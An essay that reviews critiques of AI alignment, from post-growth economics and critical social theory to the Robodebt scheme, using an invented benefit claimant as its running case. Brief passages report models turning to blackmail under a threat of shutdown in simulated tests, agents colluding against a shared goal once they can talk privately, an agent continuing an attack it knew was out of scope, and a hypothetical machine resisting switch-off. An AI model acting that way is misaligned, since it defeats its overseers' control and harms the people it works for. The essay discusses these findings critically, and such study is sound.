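In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to the economy that produces AI. They belong to the post-growth school, which thinks rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They argue that the present economy is not aligned with human wellbeing or a sustainable environment, and that AI companies within it are under pressure to grow and outpace their rivals. People who build AI under those conditions can hardly expect it to serve wellbeing. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who expects the rich to use AI to replace workers: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

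Their remedies include turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, capping the energy that data centres use, and favouring AI tools over agents that make their own decisions. They would also replace optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. A satisficing planner might try to give everyone enough food and housing while keeping carbon emissions under a limit, whereas an optimising planner would maximise GDP.

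Competition plausibly makes AI less safe, since a company in a race has less time for testing. The argument is weaker where it moves from a company's goals to a model's. The paper warns that developers would be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", but developers train models to predict text and complete tasks, and a profit-seeking company's model need not seek profit. A cooperative could just as easily train a model that cheats on its tests. Satisficing may also help less than it seems. A machine with the modest goal of keeping everyone fed would still have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not feed anyone afterwards. O'Neill and his colleagues take such dangers seriously and think the existential risk from AI could exceed that from climate change.

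Society also shapes AI through the text that models learn from. In simulated tests at Anthropic, many leading models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, think it is a mistake to treat this as a malfunction. In their view, the models have learned how people treat each other when one side has all the power, and blackmail is the extreme end of a range that includes ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They may well be right about where the behaviour comes from. But if the operator did not want blackmail, the system is still not doing what the operator intends, so misalignment remains an accurate name for the behaviour.

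Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes the economic argument to its limit with a thought experiment. He supposes that engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment and that superintelligent machines then run firms in an economy with almost no limits on markets. Firms grow by reinvesting the money they keep, which in simplified form is

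RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where RE is retained earnings, F is output, w is the wage and L the amount of labour, K is capital, i is the return that goes to its owners, δ is wear on equipment, and g is net taxes.

Firms that retain more of their earnings grow faster and crowd out the rest, whether or not anyone chose growth as their goal. Paying workers or owners reduces what a firm retains, so wages fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines do all the work. Owners lose out too. Suppose two firms start at size 100 and each earns 10 percent of its size a year. One pays half its earnings to its owners and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other has no owners to pay and grows by 10 percent. After fifty years, the first is at about 1,150 and the second at about 11,700. Machines replace the senior managers too, and firms end up producing mostly for one another.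 Pueyo finds some hope in this, because if the rich are in as much danger as everyone else, they have a reason to support degrowth, a smaller economy that shares more.

Pueyo made the scenario extreme on purpose. Real governments tax firms and real shareholders demand dividends, though he doubts that such restraints could survive global competition. The thought experiment also does not refute the idea of alignment. A machine that served even its own shareholders' welfare would not cut off their income, so everyone is ruined because the machine is aligned with the market instead. The scenario also doesn't help critics who think superintelligence is impossible, because it assumes that superintelligence arrives.

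### Corporations as the feared machine

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks people who fear superintelligence have described something that already exists. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields because it lacks the insight to question whether it should. Chiang writes that machines without this insight already exist, and "we just call them corporations". He explains the fear of AI as projection by technology executives, who imagine that a superintelligence would behave as their own companies do. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his charge that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

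In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that fusion power will never exist. He is right that a resemblance between corporations and a future machine doesn't show that the machine is imaginary. If anything, the resemblance supports the worry about such a machine, because corporations protect themselves, acquire resources and lobby against rules that would limit them, much as Bostrom expects a machine with almost any goal to do. Corporations do this even though they rely on employees who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and a machine would not have that weakness. Even if the projection theory correctly explains where the fear comes from, the fear may still be justified.

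Chiang made a better argument in 2023, in a New Yorker essay that compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* reproduces a passage in which he describes his doomsday scenario as "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class". He argues that building AI that refuses to help with this would be like trying to stop McKinsey by opening a consultancy that sells only kindly advice. Large companies would keep hiring McKinsey because it does more for their shareholders. Vumetric's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes his conclusion that it will always be possible to build AI that puts shareholder value above everything, and that most companies will prefer it. This argument doesn't depend on the analogy between corporations and machines. On this argument, direct alignment will sell and social alignment often won't,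 and better engineering cannot change what customers want, but law could by making the harmful uses expensive.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends laws of that kind. It calls for making companies pay for the energy and environmental costs of AI, taxing their profits properly, enforcing antitrust law and giving companies duties to people other than their majority shareholders. The essay separates the social problems of AI from the technological ones so that each gets a suitable remedy, and its proposals are not meant to slow the technology down.

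### Aligned parts and harmful wholes

In all these arguments, the fault lies with someone or something that has the wrong goal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that harm can arise even when every system has an acceptable goal and follows it. Großmann argues that many institutions depend on the effort it takes to use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benefit office can hear 300 appeals a month and usually receives 200. AI assistants then make appealing so easy that 5,000 people do it in one month. Each assistant has lawfully done what its user asked, but the office now needs more than sixteen months to hear those appeals, and people with strong cases wait behind people with no case.

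AI can also change the world it measures. Großmann describes work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. A force that always sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded crime will go to the first every day, record more offences there, and never learn that the second has just as much crime. Ensign and colleagues found that this runaway feedback can occur even if police record crime accurately wherever they go.

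Some experiments suggest that groups of AI agents behave worse than their members. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single models with organisations of several, using models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its chatbot, Claude. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but did worse when judged by the ethical principles. In an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, which Großmann also cites, agents with a shared cooperative goal sometimes began to work against it once they could talk privately, though agents that discussed colluding did not always do so. Großmann admits that none of these experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They show that current safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than that aligned parts can make a harmful whole. The example of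 the appeals office, which doesn't depend on an experiment, supports the stronger claim better.

Großmann also argues that alignment is neither well defined nor solvable. People's values differ, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. Mathematical results show that, even with a fixed set of values, no general procedure can check every possible system against every requirement. Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in a million tasks will fail about 100 times a day if people give it 100 million daily.

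The mathematical results are less alarming than they sound, because similar limits apply to ordinary software, and engineers still verify particular programs, such as those that control aircraft. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. He objects to the belief that someone will solve alignment once and for all, which he finds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand that AI development stop until that happens. He fears that people who wait for a solution will put off measures that are already necessary. But someone at the institute could accept his whole argument and conclude that development should never resume.

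### Why alignment may still be necessary

The usual reply to these critics is that alignment is necessary even if it is not sufficient. *Aligned with Whom?* says that people need to solve both the direct and the social problem, and Großmann calls alignment "an important form of risk control". Institutions govern a system by giving instructions to the people who run it, so better institutions cannot fix a system that nobody can direct. For example, a court can order a benefit office to stop cutting off claimants before a hearing, but the order achieves nothing if the system does not follow the office's instructions.

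Some of the critics' remedies depend on direct alignment. *Aligned with Whom?* suggests imposing norms on AI systems as well as on their operators. It points out that bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was in the decisions of individual loan officers. A regulator who forbids a lending model to discriminate relies on engineers to make the model comply.

The strength of this reply depends on the system. An office that dislikes its fraud model can switch it off and go back to choosing claims by hand, so the critics are right that control is rarely the difficulty with such software. Agents are a harder case. Großmann quotes METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, whose investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that one agent noted the attack was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway. A rule about whose interests the system should serve would have helped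 only if the agent had followed it. But success at direct alignment creates another danger, because perfectly obedient machines could help a small group hold power over everyone else.

Most of these authors also keep the word "alignment" but widen it. LaCroix applies it to conflicts between groups of people, O'Neill and his colleagues to a whole economy, and *Aligned with Whom?* to the interests of everyone affected. Part of the dispute is therefore about what the word means. Misalignment is the right diagnosis for the fraud model that costs honest households 40,000 if the word has this wide sense, but the wrong one if it means only a gap between the system and its operator. Großmann warns that if every bad outcome counts as misalignment, the term explains any failure and nobody can test it. He would judge a system against a target that people fixed beforehand.

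The choice of word can still affect what people do. Officials who call the fraud model misaligned may ask its supplier for a more accurate one and never consider whether to keep paying claimants until someone has checked their cases. Officials who think only of the office's rules may overlook a bad proxy in the model. The arguments about capitalism and corporations give little guidance on benefit offices or police forces, which have no shareholders but can do the same kind of damage.

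## How critical social theory explains the harm

Critical social theorists think an institution can harm people through the way it makes calculations about them, even when its officials are honest and the law they apply is generous. This explanation does not depend on the pursuit of profit, and most of it is older than machine learning.

Critical social theory takes its name from an essay that the philosopher Max Horkheimer published in exile from Nazi Germany, *Traditionelle und kritische Theorie* (1937). In the English version, *Traditional and Critical Theory* (Horkheimer, 2002), he describes traditional theory as a few general statements from which scientists work out what to expect in particular cases. Horkheimer accepted this method and thought a more just society could use it too. He objected that scientists took the facts as given, without asking how society had produced them or how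 it used their findings.

Critical theorists study society itself. They want to do more than remove "one or other abuse", because Horkheimer thought abuses follow from the way a society is organised. Since people created that organisation, mostly without planning it, they can change it. A machine-learning model belongs with what Horkheimer called traditional theory, not critical theory. Engineers can keep improving its predictions of benefit fraud without asking why the benefits office wants them.

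Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas developed Horkheimer's ideas in what became known as the Frankfurt School. Michel Foucault in Paris and the American philosopher Iris Marion Young worked outside it and disagreed with it on many points. These writers never produced a joint theory, but each helps to explain part of what could happen to one honest claimant.

### A person becomes a record

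Suppose a woman called Dana cleans offices on irregular shifts and receives housing benefit. She has moved twice in the past year because her landlords sold the flats. She has also reported her monthly income late three times because her employer is slow to send payslips. The benefit office's file on her shows two changes of address and three late reports, but the form has no space to record the part her landlords and employer played.

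Horkheimer wrote that facts are "socially preformed" in two ways, through the history of the thing perceived and through the history of how people perceive it. Dana's late reports are an example. Her employer's habits caused them, and an official notices them because somebody once decided that claimants must report their own income and put a box for it on the form.

Marcuse gave a similar example in his 1964 book *One-Dimensional Man*, where he criticised what he called technological rationality, the habit of taking a problem seriously only once it can be measured and managed. Researchers at an American electrical factory had interviewed workers about their complaints. One man said that the piece rates for his job were too low. The interviewer learned that his wife was in hospital and he was worried about the bills, so the researchers restated his complaint to say that his present earnings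 did not cover his present obligations. The new version is more precise, and a manager could act on it, but it leaves out his claim that the job was underpaid for everyone who did it. Dana's file similarly treats a shortage of secure housing as a fact about Dana.

Habermas used welfare law as a main example in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He wrote that a claimant's situation, which is part of a whole life, must undergo a "violent abstraction" before an administration can deal with it. He did not want to return to charity, because the same law that reduces Dana to a file also gives her a right to the money. So abstraction cannot be the whole harm. Forms are useful, as Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of AI with bureaucracy also suggests. Without them, Dana's rent might depend on whether an official liked her.

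### The record becomes a score

The office's model turns the file into a probability of fraud. A simple version would use the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −4 + 0.8a + 0.6r

where p is the probability, a is the number of address changes in the past year and r is the number of late reports. The numbers −4, 0.8 and 0.6 come from fitting the formula to old cases. For Dana, z is −0.6 and p is about 35 percent. If her payslips had come on time, it would have been about 8 percent. A claimant with no moves and no late reports scores about 2 percent.

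In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written in American exile during the Second World War, Adorno and Horkheimer asked why people's growing power over nature had failed to set them free. They answered that reason had been reduced to a technique of control, which Horkheimer later called instrumental reason, and that people who learn to dominate nature this way also dominate each other. In the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they write that whatever fails "the standard of calculability and utility" comes under suspicion, including ideas of human rights. The formula for Dana's score has no term for her right to the benefit or her reason for being late.

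The book's central thesis is that "myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to mythology." Early people told myths partly to explain and control the world, and modern people can end up submitting to their own calculations as if they were fate. An official does this when he treats 35 percent, which summarizes what the office once recorded about other people, as a fact about Dana.

Two Belgian scholars, the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, thought big data had changed this kind of rule. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), they contrast data mining with older statistics, which compared people with an average or a norm. Everyone could see the norm, and so could argue about it. Data mining seems to take its patterns straight from life without any norm, and they call the result "a-normative objectivity".

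Rouvroy and Berns describe algorithmic governmentality as a process in which institutions gather data, search it for correlations, and act on what people are likely to do. The profile combines details about a person, such as a late form, with data about a group she may not know she belongs to, such as people who move often and report late, so nobody has to ask her anything. The term "a-normative" describes how such a model looks to its users better than how people build it. Somebody chose to search for fraud instead of people who were missing out on benefits, and decided which old cases counted as fraud.

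In *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, Dan McQuillan, who teaches at Goldsmiths in London, traces the harm to the mathematics of neural networks. He points out that a network used for sorting cases divides a total probability of one among its possible labels and picks the label with the largest share, so it always picks one, however weak the evidence. If the network's raw scores for a claim are 0.2 for "fraud" and 0.1 for "honest", the usual conversion turns them into about 52 and 48 percent, and the network labels the claim "fraud".

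McQuillan also observes that machine learning sorts people by their distance from one another in an abstract space of data, and he calls treating that distance as a natural affinity "the logic of statistical segregation". He concludes that AI would automate discrimination even in a society that wasn't racist, because its core operations sort people this way. That conclusion is too strong, because the office could use the same operations to find people who had never claimed what they were owed and send them money. It could also ignore any score as uncertain as 52 percent. McQuillan's claim that decision boundaries "will determine the distribution of services and sanctions" is more defensible, because the office decides what those services and sanctions are.

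### The score crosses a threshold

The office has enough staff to investigate 500 claims a month. This month the 500th-highest score is 30 percent, so Dana's 35 percent puts her on the list. If the office had enough staff for only 200 investigations, the cutoff might be 45 percent and she would not be on the list, even though her conduct would be the same.

Foucault's 1978 lectures explain this step best. *Recursive Power*, by McKelvey and Roberge, quotes his definition of governmentality as the institutions, calculations and tactics that permit a form of power with "the population as its principal target". Foucault illustrated the idea with theft. A legal code forbids theft and fixes a punishment. A disciplinary institution, such as a prison, watches thieves and tries to correct them. A government that thinks about the population asks how common theft is, what it costs, what it would cost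 to suppress, and how much society can tolerate.

A fraud office that sets its cutoff by its budget is managing a rate, and it accepts a certain number of false positives. Its managers can therefore know that most of their flags are wrong and still consider the system a success. They work at a level where Dana is one of 500, so they are not necessarily callous.

Foucault also thought that power produces conduct as well as forbidding it. A claimant who has heard about the model may put off moving out of a damp flat, or keep every document for years, because she has started to govern herself to suit the score. An audit of the office's decisions would miss this effect, because the office never made a decision about her.

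### An official acts

The official who opens Dana's case sees a flag and a list of risk factors. He suspends her payments and writes to ask for the three missing payslips within fourteen days. Her employer takes three weeks to send them. By then the office's staff, who have all followed the procedure, have closed the claim as unverified and asked her to repay four months of benefit.

Habermas distinguishes two ways for people to coordinate what they do. They can give each other reasons until they reach an understanding, as friends, families and citizens do. Markets and administrations coordinate people through money and power, which work whether or not anyone agrees. He thought large societies need both, but that damage begins when money and power take over matters that people can settle properly only by talking. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld. The lifeworld is the stock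 of shared understandings that conversation relies on and renews. Whether Dana was dishonest is a question to settle by talking. She could have explained the payslips in a five-minute phone call, but the procedure replaced that conversation with a score and a deadline.

McQuillan follows the sociologist Max Weber in seeing bureaucracy as rational ordering from a distance, and he thinks AI is an upgrade of it. Administrators value evidence and emotional detachment from the people whose cases they handle, and after years of austerity they also have to do more with less. A model appeals to them for all these reasons, so they can adopt it without believing that they are handing power to a superior intelligence. McQuillan calls the outcome "administrative violence", a form of algorithmic violence, which is harm that people suffer through classification and procedure. He takes his examples from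 welfare systems in Sweden, Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and Australia.

This account explains why a model spreads through an office more easily than a conversation would. It explains less well why some offices use models without doing much harm. For example, two officials can be equally detached, yet one suspends payments while the other keeps paying until the review is over.

### The act becomes training data

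The office stores Dana's closed claim under "fraud or error". When engineers update the model, they include her case among the examples that train it to recognise fraud.

Suppose the office has 1,000 claimants who report late and 1,000 who report promptly, and 5 percent of each group are cheating. Because of the old scores, it investigates 400 late reporters and 40 prompt ones.

- It catches 20 cheats among the late reporters and 2 among the prompt ones.
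- It closes the claims of another 10 percent of the people it investigates because their papers do not arrive in time, which adds 40 and 4.
- Its files now show 60 cases of fraud or error among the late reporters and 6 among the prompt ones.

If the engineers treat everyone the office did not investigate as honest, the new model will rate late reporters as ten times more suspicious, even though the two groups cheat equally often. Predictive policing can produce the same kind of runaway feedback, which McQuillan calls "a feedback loop of iterative amplification".

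Engineers can fix part of the loop with ordinary technical measures. If they use only the claims that the office investigated, the rate is 15 percent for both groups (60 out of 400 and 6 out of 40). Investigating some claims at random would also help. Neither measure would correct Dana's label, because the office's files still list her as a case of fraud or error.

The model can also change Dana's life in ways that raise her score. McQuillan cites scholars who believe that risk assessment helped to drive the growth of American prisons, because a prison term weakens family ties and job prospects and so makes another offence more likely. If Dana loses her flat because her benefit stopped, she will have to move a third time, and the formula will then give her a score of about 55 percent. The model will have helped to create the evidence for its own prediction, and better handling of the training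 data would not prevent this.

Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge see loops of this kind throughout the AI industry. They give the example of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Marketing brought in clients, the clients supplied data, and the data were supposed to improve the product and bring in more clients. They call this recursive power. It joins a dispositif (Foucault's word for an arrangement of institutions, rules and tools) to a doctrine, a story about where history is going.

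In the same month of 2014, Elon Musk compared AI to a demon that people were summoning, and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, predicted cheap, reliable machine intelligence running almost invisibly behind everything. McKelvey and Roberge argue that these two stories support each other, because tales of superintelligence attract money and prestige to the field while everyday products make its growth seem inevitable. They conclude that both stories take politics out of AI, since the first postpones the problem to the far future and the second reduces it to efficiency and voluntary ethics.

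They are persuasive about what the two stories have in common, but it is harder to show that one depends on the other. Banks and insurers were scoring people long before Musk's remark, and a benefit office could buy Dana's model even if no one there had heard of superintelligence.

### No one to answer to

Dana telephones the office, but the clerk cannot reopen a closed claim. The analyst says the model only ranks people, the supplier says the office chose the cutoff, and the manager says the ministry chose the size of his staff. All of them are telling the truth. Rouvroy and Berns explain that Dana had no chance to answer before the decision because the system acted on a profile and never addressed her. Young explains why Dana may find no culprit afterwards.

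In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is about to convert her building. She cannot afford a flat near her job, and because the buses are poor she spends her savings on a car. When she finds a flat, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She faces homelessness, although the people she deals with have mostly treated her decently and acted within the law. Young calls this structural injustice, which can occur without anyone doing wrong, when the ordinary actions of many people combine to put some at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities.

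Young distinguished structural injustice from wrongs by individuals and from deliberately unjust policies. If a minister learns that a scheme is unlawful and keeps it running, he is personally to blame, and it would be a mistake to spread that blame across society. Her theory applies to the part of the harm that people cannot attribute to particular culprits.

In *The Ethics of AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) extends Young's idea to digital technology. He argues that millions of people supply the data for prediction systems by using ordinary apps, each believing that the choice is private and harmless. He borrows Young's term "serial collectivity" for people who behave alike without a common purpose. He thinks users are therefore jointly responsible for what companies do with the data, even though none of them intended it.

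This account fits an advertising platform or a credit scorer better than it fits Dana's office, whose model learned from files that claimants had to fill in. Mühlhoff says that Young concentrated on state institutions and that he adjusted her account to cover private companies, so her original version fits a benefit office better.

### What these authors want done

Writers who apply these theories to AI agree on much of what causes the harm but far less on how to address it. In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), Mühlhoff calls on AI ethics to move beyond debates about alignment and promises of technical fixes. He says that an ambitious ethics should ask whether the companies that build and deploy AI have the right values, and that making them "align" means regulating the industry according to a democratic political will.

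Mühlhoff thinks citizens have to form movements that demand the rules, and this is what he means by collective responsibility. He doesn't expect people to bring about change by choosing better apps, which would leave the industry's power where it is, and he doesn't want them to wait for politicians. His idea follows Young's distinction between liability, which concerns who was at fault, and political responsibility, which concerns what people can change from now on. In Young's account, a person's share of political responsibility depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others. The head of Dana's office would have a large share because he could change the rule on suspensions. Claimants would also have a share because they have the strongest interest in changing it.

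Rouvroy also looks to law. She published her 2014 talk with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), and its subtitle refers to a move towards "a new rule of law". Habermas was more cautious, because he thought detailed regulation could crowd out discussion. For schools and families, he preferred procedures that let the people involved argue their case and reach a settlement. The equivalent for Dana would be a hearing before her payments stopped.

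Rosalie Waelen, a philosopher of technology, thinks AI ethics is already a critical theory, though its practitioners seldom notice. She sorts its principles by how they relate to power. Transparency and privacy give people power to do something, such as find out why an office flagged them. Fairness and accountability protect them from the power others have over them. Waelen would therefore add an analysis of power to the usual checklist of principles. In the case of Dana's office, an analyst would ask what Dana can find out and contest, who can make her do what, which laws and budgets give them that ability, and how the system changes how she behaves.

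Mühlhoff is much more critical of such principles. He calls ethical guidelines "toothless" and says that academics who measure the fairness of AI systems provide a free service to the industry. Waelen's approach seems more useful to someone who already works in the office. But Mühlhoff has a point that the office may adopt her questions and ignore the answers if no law requires it to act on them.

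McQuillan wants people to reject "AI realism", his term for the belief that a future run by AI is inevitable. He proposes people's councils, which are open assemblies where everyone has an equal say, and workers' councils, including among the people who build AI. The councils would federate to act on a larger scale, and he gives the Kurdish-led region of Rojava in north-eastern Syria as a working example. Before asking how accurate an AI system is, he would ask how it changes the burden of caring for others, which falls mostly on people with little power. He wants to destroy the present kind of optimisation because he thinks reforming it is not enough.

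The deepest disagreement is about the state. Mühlhoff says a democratic state has a mandate to control power and people should support it in doing so. McQuillan thinks the damage happens in the state's own offices. McKelvey and Roberge believe AI shapes states more than states shape AI. If they are right, the laws Mühlhoff favours will be weak or late. They put their hope in criticism and a more deliberative civil society. They also fault writers on algorithmic governmentality for describing it as a static iron cage, and say it has to keep adapting to survive.

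McQuillan's councils would face practical problems too. An assembly could decide whether the office should use a model at all, or whether it should keep paying people during a review, but it could hardly hear 10,000 claims a month. Dana might also prefer a distant official to a meeting of neighbours, some of whom dislike her. McQuillan acknowledges that defenders of bureaucracy think its rigid rules limit officials' prejudices, but he says little about what would limit a council's.

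A hearing before any suspension, with benefits paid in the meantime, would have spared Dana most of what happened to her. An ordinary change in the law could require this, which fits poorly with Horkheimer's view that single abuses are tied to the whole structure of society. He could reply that the next budget cut would bring the abuse back in another form, and it might, but Dana would still have kept her flat.

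### A theory that may fit any outcome

Critics have long complained that no evidence could count against theories of this kind. The philosopher Karl Popper, who argued with Adorno about method in 1961, held that a theory explains nothing if it is compatible with every possible outcome. Some passages are open to this criticism. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno write that intellectual resistance to enlightenment "merely increases its strength", so both submission and resistance confirm their view. McKelvey and Roberge treat Watson's quiz win as a display of AI's power, and they treat IBM's decision to cut back its ambitions, after it found that it had little to sell, as the same power adapting itself.

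Mühlhoff openly writes for a sympathetic audience and does not try to persuade sceptics. He describes AI systems as assemblages of people, machines and data, and says he favours this view because it opens up criticism, not because it is truer than other views. He could fairly add that every researcher chooses which questions to ask, and that evidence cannot refute such a choice. But this would defend only his perspective, not the claim that harm lies in existing systems of governance, which is a claim about the world.

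The explanation of Dana's case can be tested, because each step in it could turn out to be false of a real office. Its staff might telephone people before suspending payments. Its engineers might remove the cases in which an appeal succeeded, so that mistakes never reach the next model. People who report late might really cheat more often. Comparisons could also count against the theories. If buying a more accurate model reduced wrongful suspensions as much as giving everyone a hearing did, Habermas's stress on conversation would look misplaced. The larger claim that the whole society is organised for domination remains untestable, but the explanation of Dana's case does not need it.

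### A missing standard of what is good

The philosopher Nancy Fraser raised a different problem in a 1981 essay on Foucault. She wrote that he had described modern power with great skill but used the word "power" for almost every way in which people shape one another. Some of those ways must be acceptable, since no society could do without them. Foucault still urged resistance, and Fraser asked why struggle should be preferable to submission. Habermas made a similar objection a few years later and called Foucault's position cryptonormative, meaning that it relied on values Foucault never stated or defended.

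The office exercises power when it stops Dana's benefit, but also when it taxes other people to pay for it. We cannot use a theory that only detects power to tell which of these acts is wrong. McQuillan has the same problem when he calls "fascist" any logic that begins with the most vulnerable groups in order to optimise the whole population, because a vaccination campaign may also begin with them. He needs a standard beyond the word "fascist" to separate the two cases.

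Foucault answered that he did not think everything was bad, only that everything was dangerous, so there was always something to do. This is a reason to stay alert, but it gives an official little help in choosing between two dangerous policies. Other members of the tradition state a standard. For Habermas, a rule is justified only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. Young wanted people to be able to develop their capacities and take part in deciding the conditions of their lives. Waelen's standards are emancipation and empowerment. Mühlhoff wants scholars to begin with critique and then make moral judgements, and he urges those who hesitate to judge to do so.

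The Frankfurt School's early work is more explicit about its standards than its reputation suggests. Horkheimer wrote in 1937 of a concern for "reasonable conditions of life". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* cautions against separating *Dialectic of Enlightenment* from the rest of his work. openDemocracy's *It only needs all* finds a standard even in that bleak book, namely that scientific and technological rationality is a force for good only when people tie it to the goal of a full life for everyone.

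These standards give grounds to condemn how the office treated Dana. She could hardly accept a rule that stopped her rent money before anybody had asked her a question, and most taxpayers might reject it too if they imagined themselves in her place. The standards are much less precise about how many honest people an office may investigate to catch one cheat, or how much fraud it should tolerate. Reasonable people would still disagree about these questions after a free discussion, and would have to settle them by a vote.

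### Explaining harm by its beneficiaries

Critical theorists often explain a harmful arrangement by saying whose interests it serves. Mühlhoff writes that discrimination, bias and opacity in AI "primarily serve economic interests" and maintain differences in power. The political theorist Jon Elster criticised this style of explanation among Marxists in the 1980s. He argued that the benefit somebody gets from a thing does not explain why it exists, unless there is a process by which the benefit helps produce or maintain it. For example, the fact that umbrella sellers benefit from rain does not explain why it rains.

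Some harms have no obvious beneficiary. If an office wrongly stops payments to thousands of people and a court orders it to repay them with interest, the government may lose more than it saved. A theorist determined to find a beneficiary will find one, perhaps the software supplier, but that does not show that the system was introduced for the supplier's profit.

Mühlhoff partly answers Elster by saying that structures emerge when many small forces coalesce into larger patterns, without anyone having to direct them. Foucault thought something similar, and Young's example of Sandy works the same way. Young explains the threat of homelessness through the decisions of developers, landlords and employers, and never says that it arose because somebody gained from it. But "coalesce" only names the process, and a theorist has to describe how it happens to answer Elster fully.

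A manager in a benefit office might buy a model and report the money it recovers. As in the earlier fraud example, the losses of wrongly flagged households do not appear in his accounts. The ministry sees savings and renews the contract, and other offices buy the same model. People with money and lawyers complain effectively when a system hurts them, so the office soon corrects the errors that affect them, while errors that affect people like Dana persist. Nobody has to intend this harm, which lasts because the people who suffer it cannot easily impose consequences on the people who decide.

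Evidence could also disprove this version of the explanation. If it is right, an office that had to compensate every household it wrongly cut off, from its own budget and within a month, would raise its cutoff or stop suspending payments during reviews. If the office changed nothing, something other than hidden costs would have to explain its behaviour.

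## What public inquiries and courts found

Dana's office is invented, but governments in Australia and the Netherlands have treated real people much as it treated her. Investigators in both countries later questioned the officials and ministers responsible. A Dutch court also ruled on a law that let officials search linked government records for likely fraudsters.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

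Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who loses a job can therefore get help while out of work, even if they earned a good wage earlier in the year. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government pursued people for benefit debts it had calculated in a different way.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents. In her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

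The human services department, which paid benefits, compared the income each recipient had declared with the totals that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole tax year. If the two did not match, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It treated any fortnight in which the average was too high as an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back, with a possible 10 percent penalty.

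Suppose a man earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and lives on benefit for the next 13. His employer correctly reports paying him 26,000 that year. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives an income of 1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is 600 a fortnight, less half of any income above 200.

- His real income on benefit was zero, so he was entitled to 600 a fortnight, or 7,800 in all, and he received exactly that.
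- According to the averaged figures, he was entitled to only 200 a fortnight, or 2,600 in all.
- The software therefore finds a debt of 5,200, and the penalty raises it to 5,720.

The man owes nothing, although every figure in the calculation was correct. Averaging also understates what he earned while he was working, but he claimed no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the calculated debt. If his employer had given exact dates, the software would have divided the money among the first 13 fortnights and found no debt, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

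The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not, and that the method is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

### What the department automated

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Officials selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Officers occasionally used averaging, often with the person's agreement.

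Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, and the government later added more years. The department now treated the employer's total as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which equalled the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

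People had to account for wages from as long as five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Letters also went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people got in touch. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

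Dana lost her benefit because nobody phoned her about her payslips, and Robodebt's designers saved money by removing such calls. This supports the critical theorists' claim that procedures replace conversations.

### Who knew

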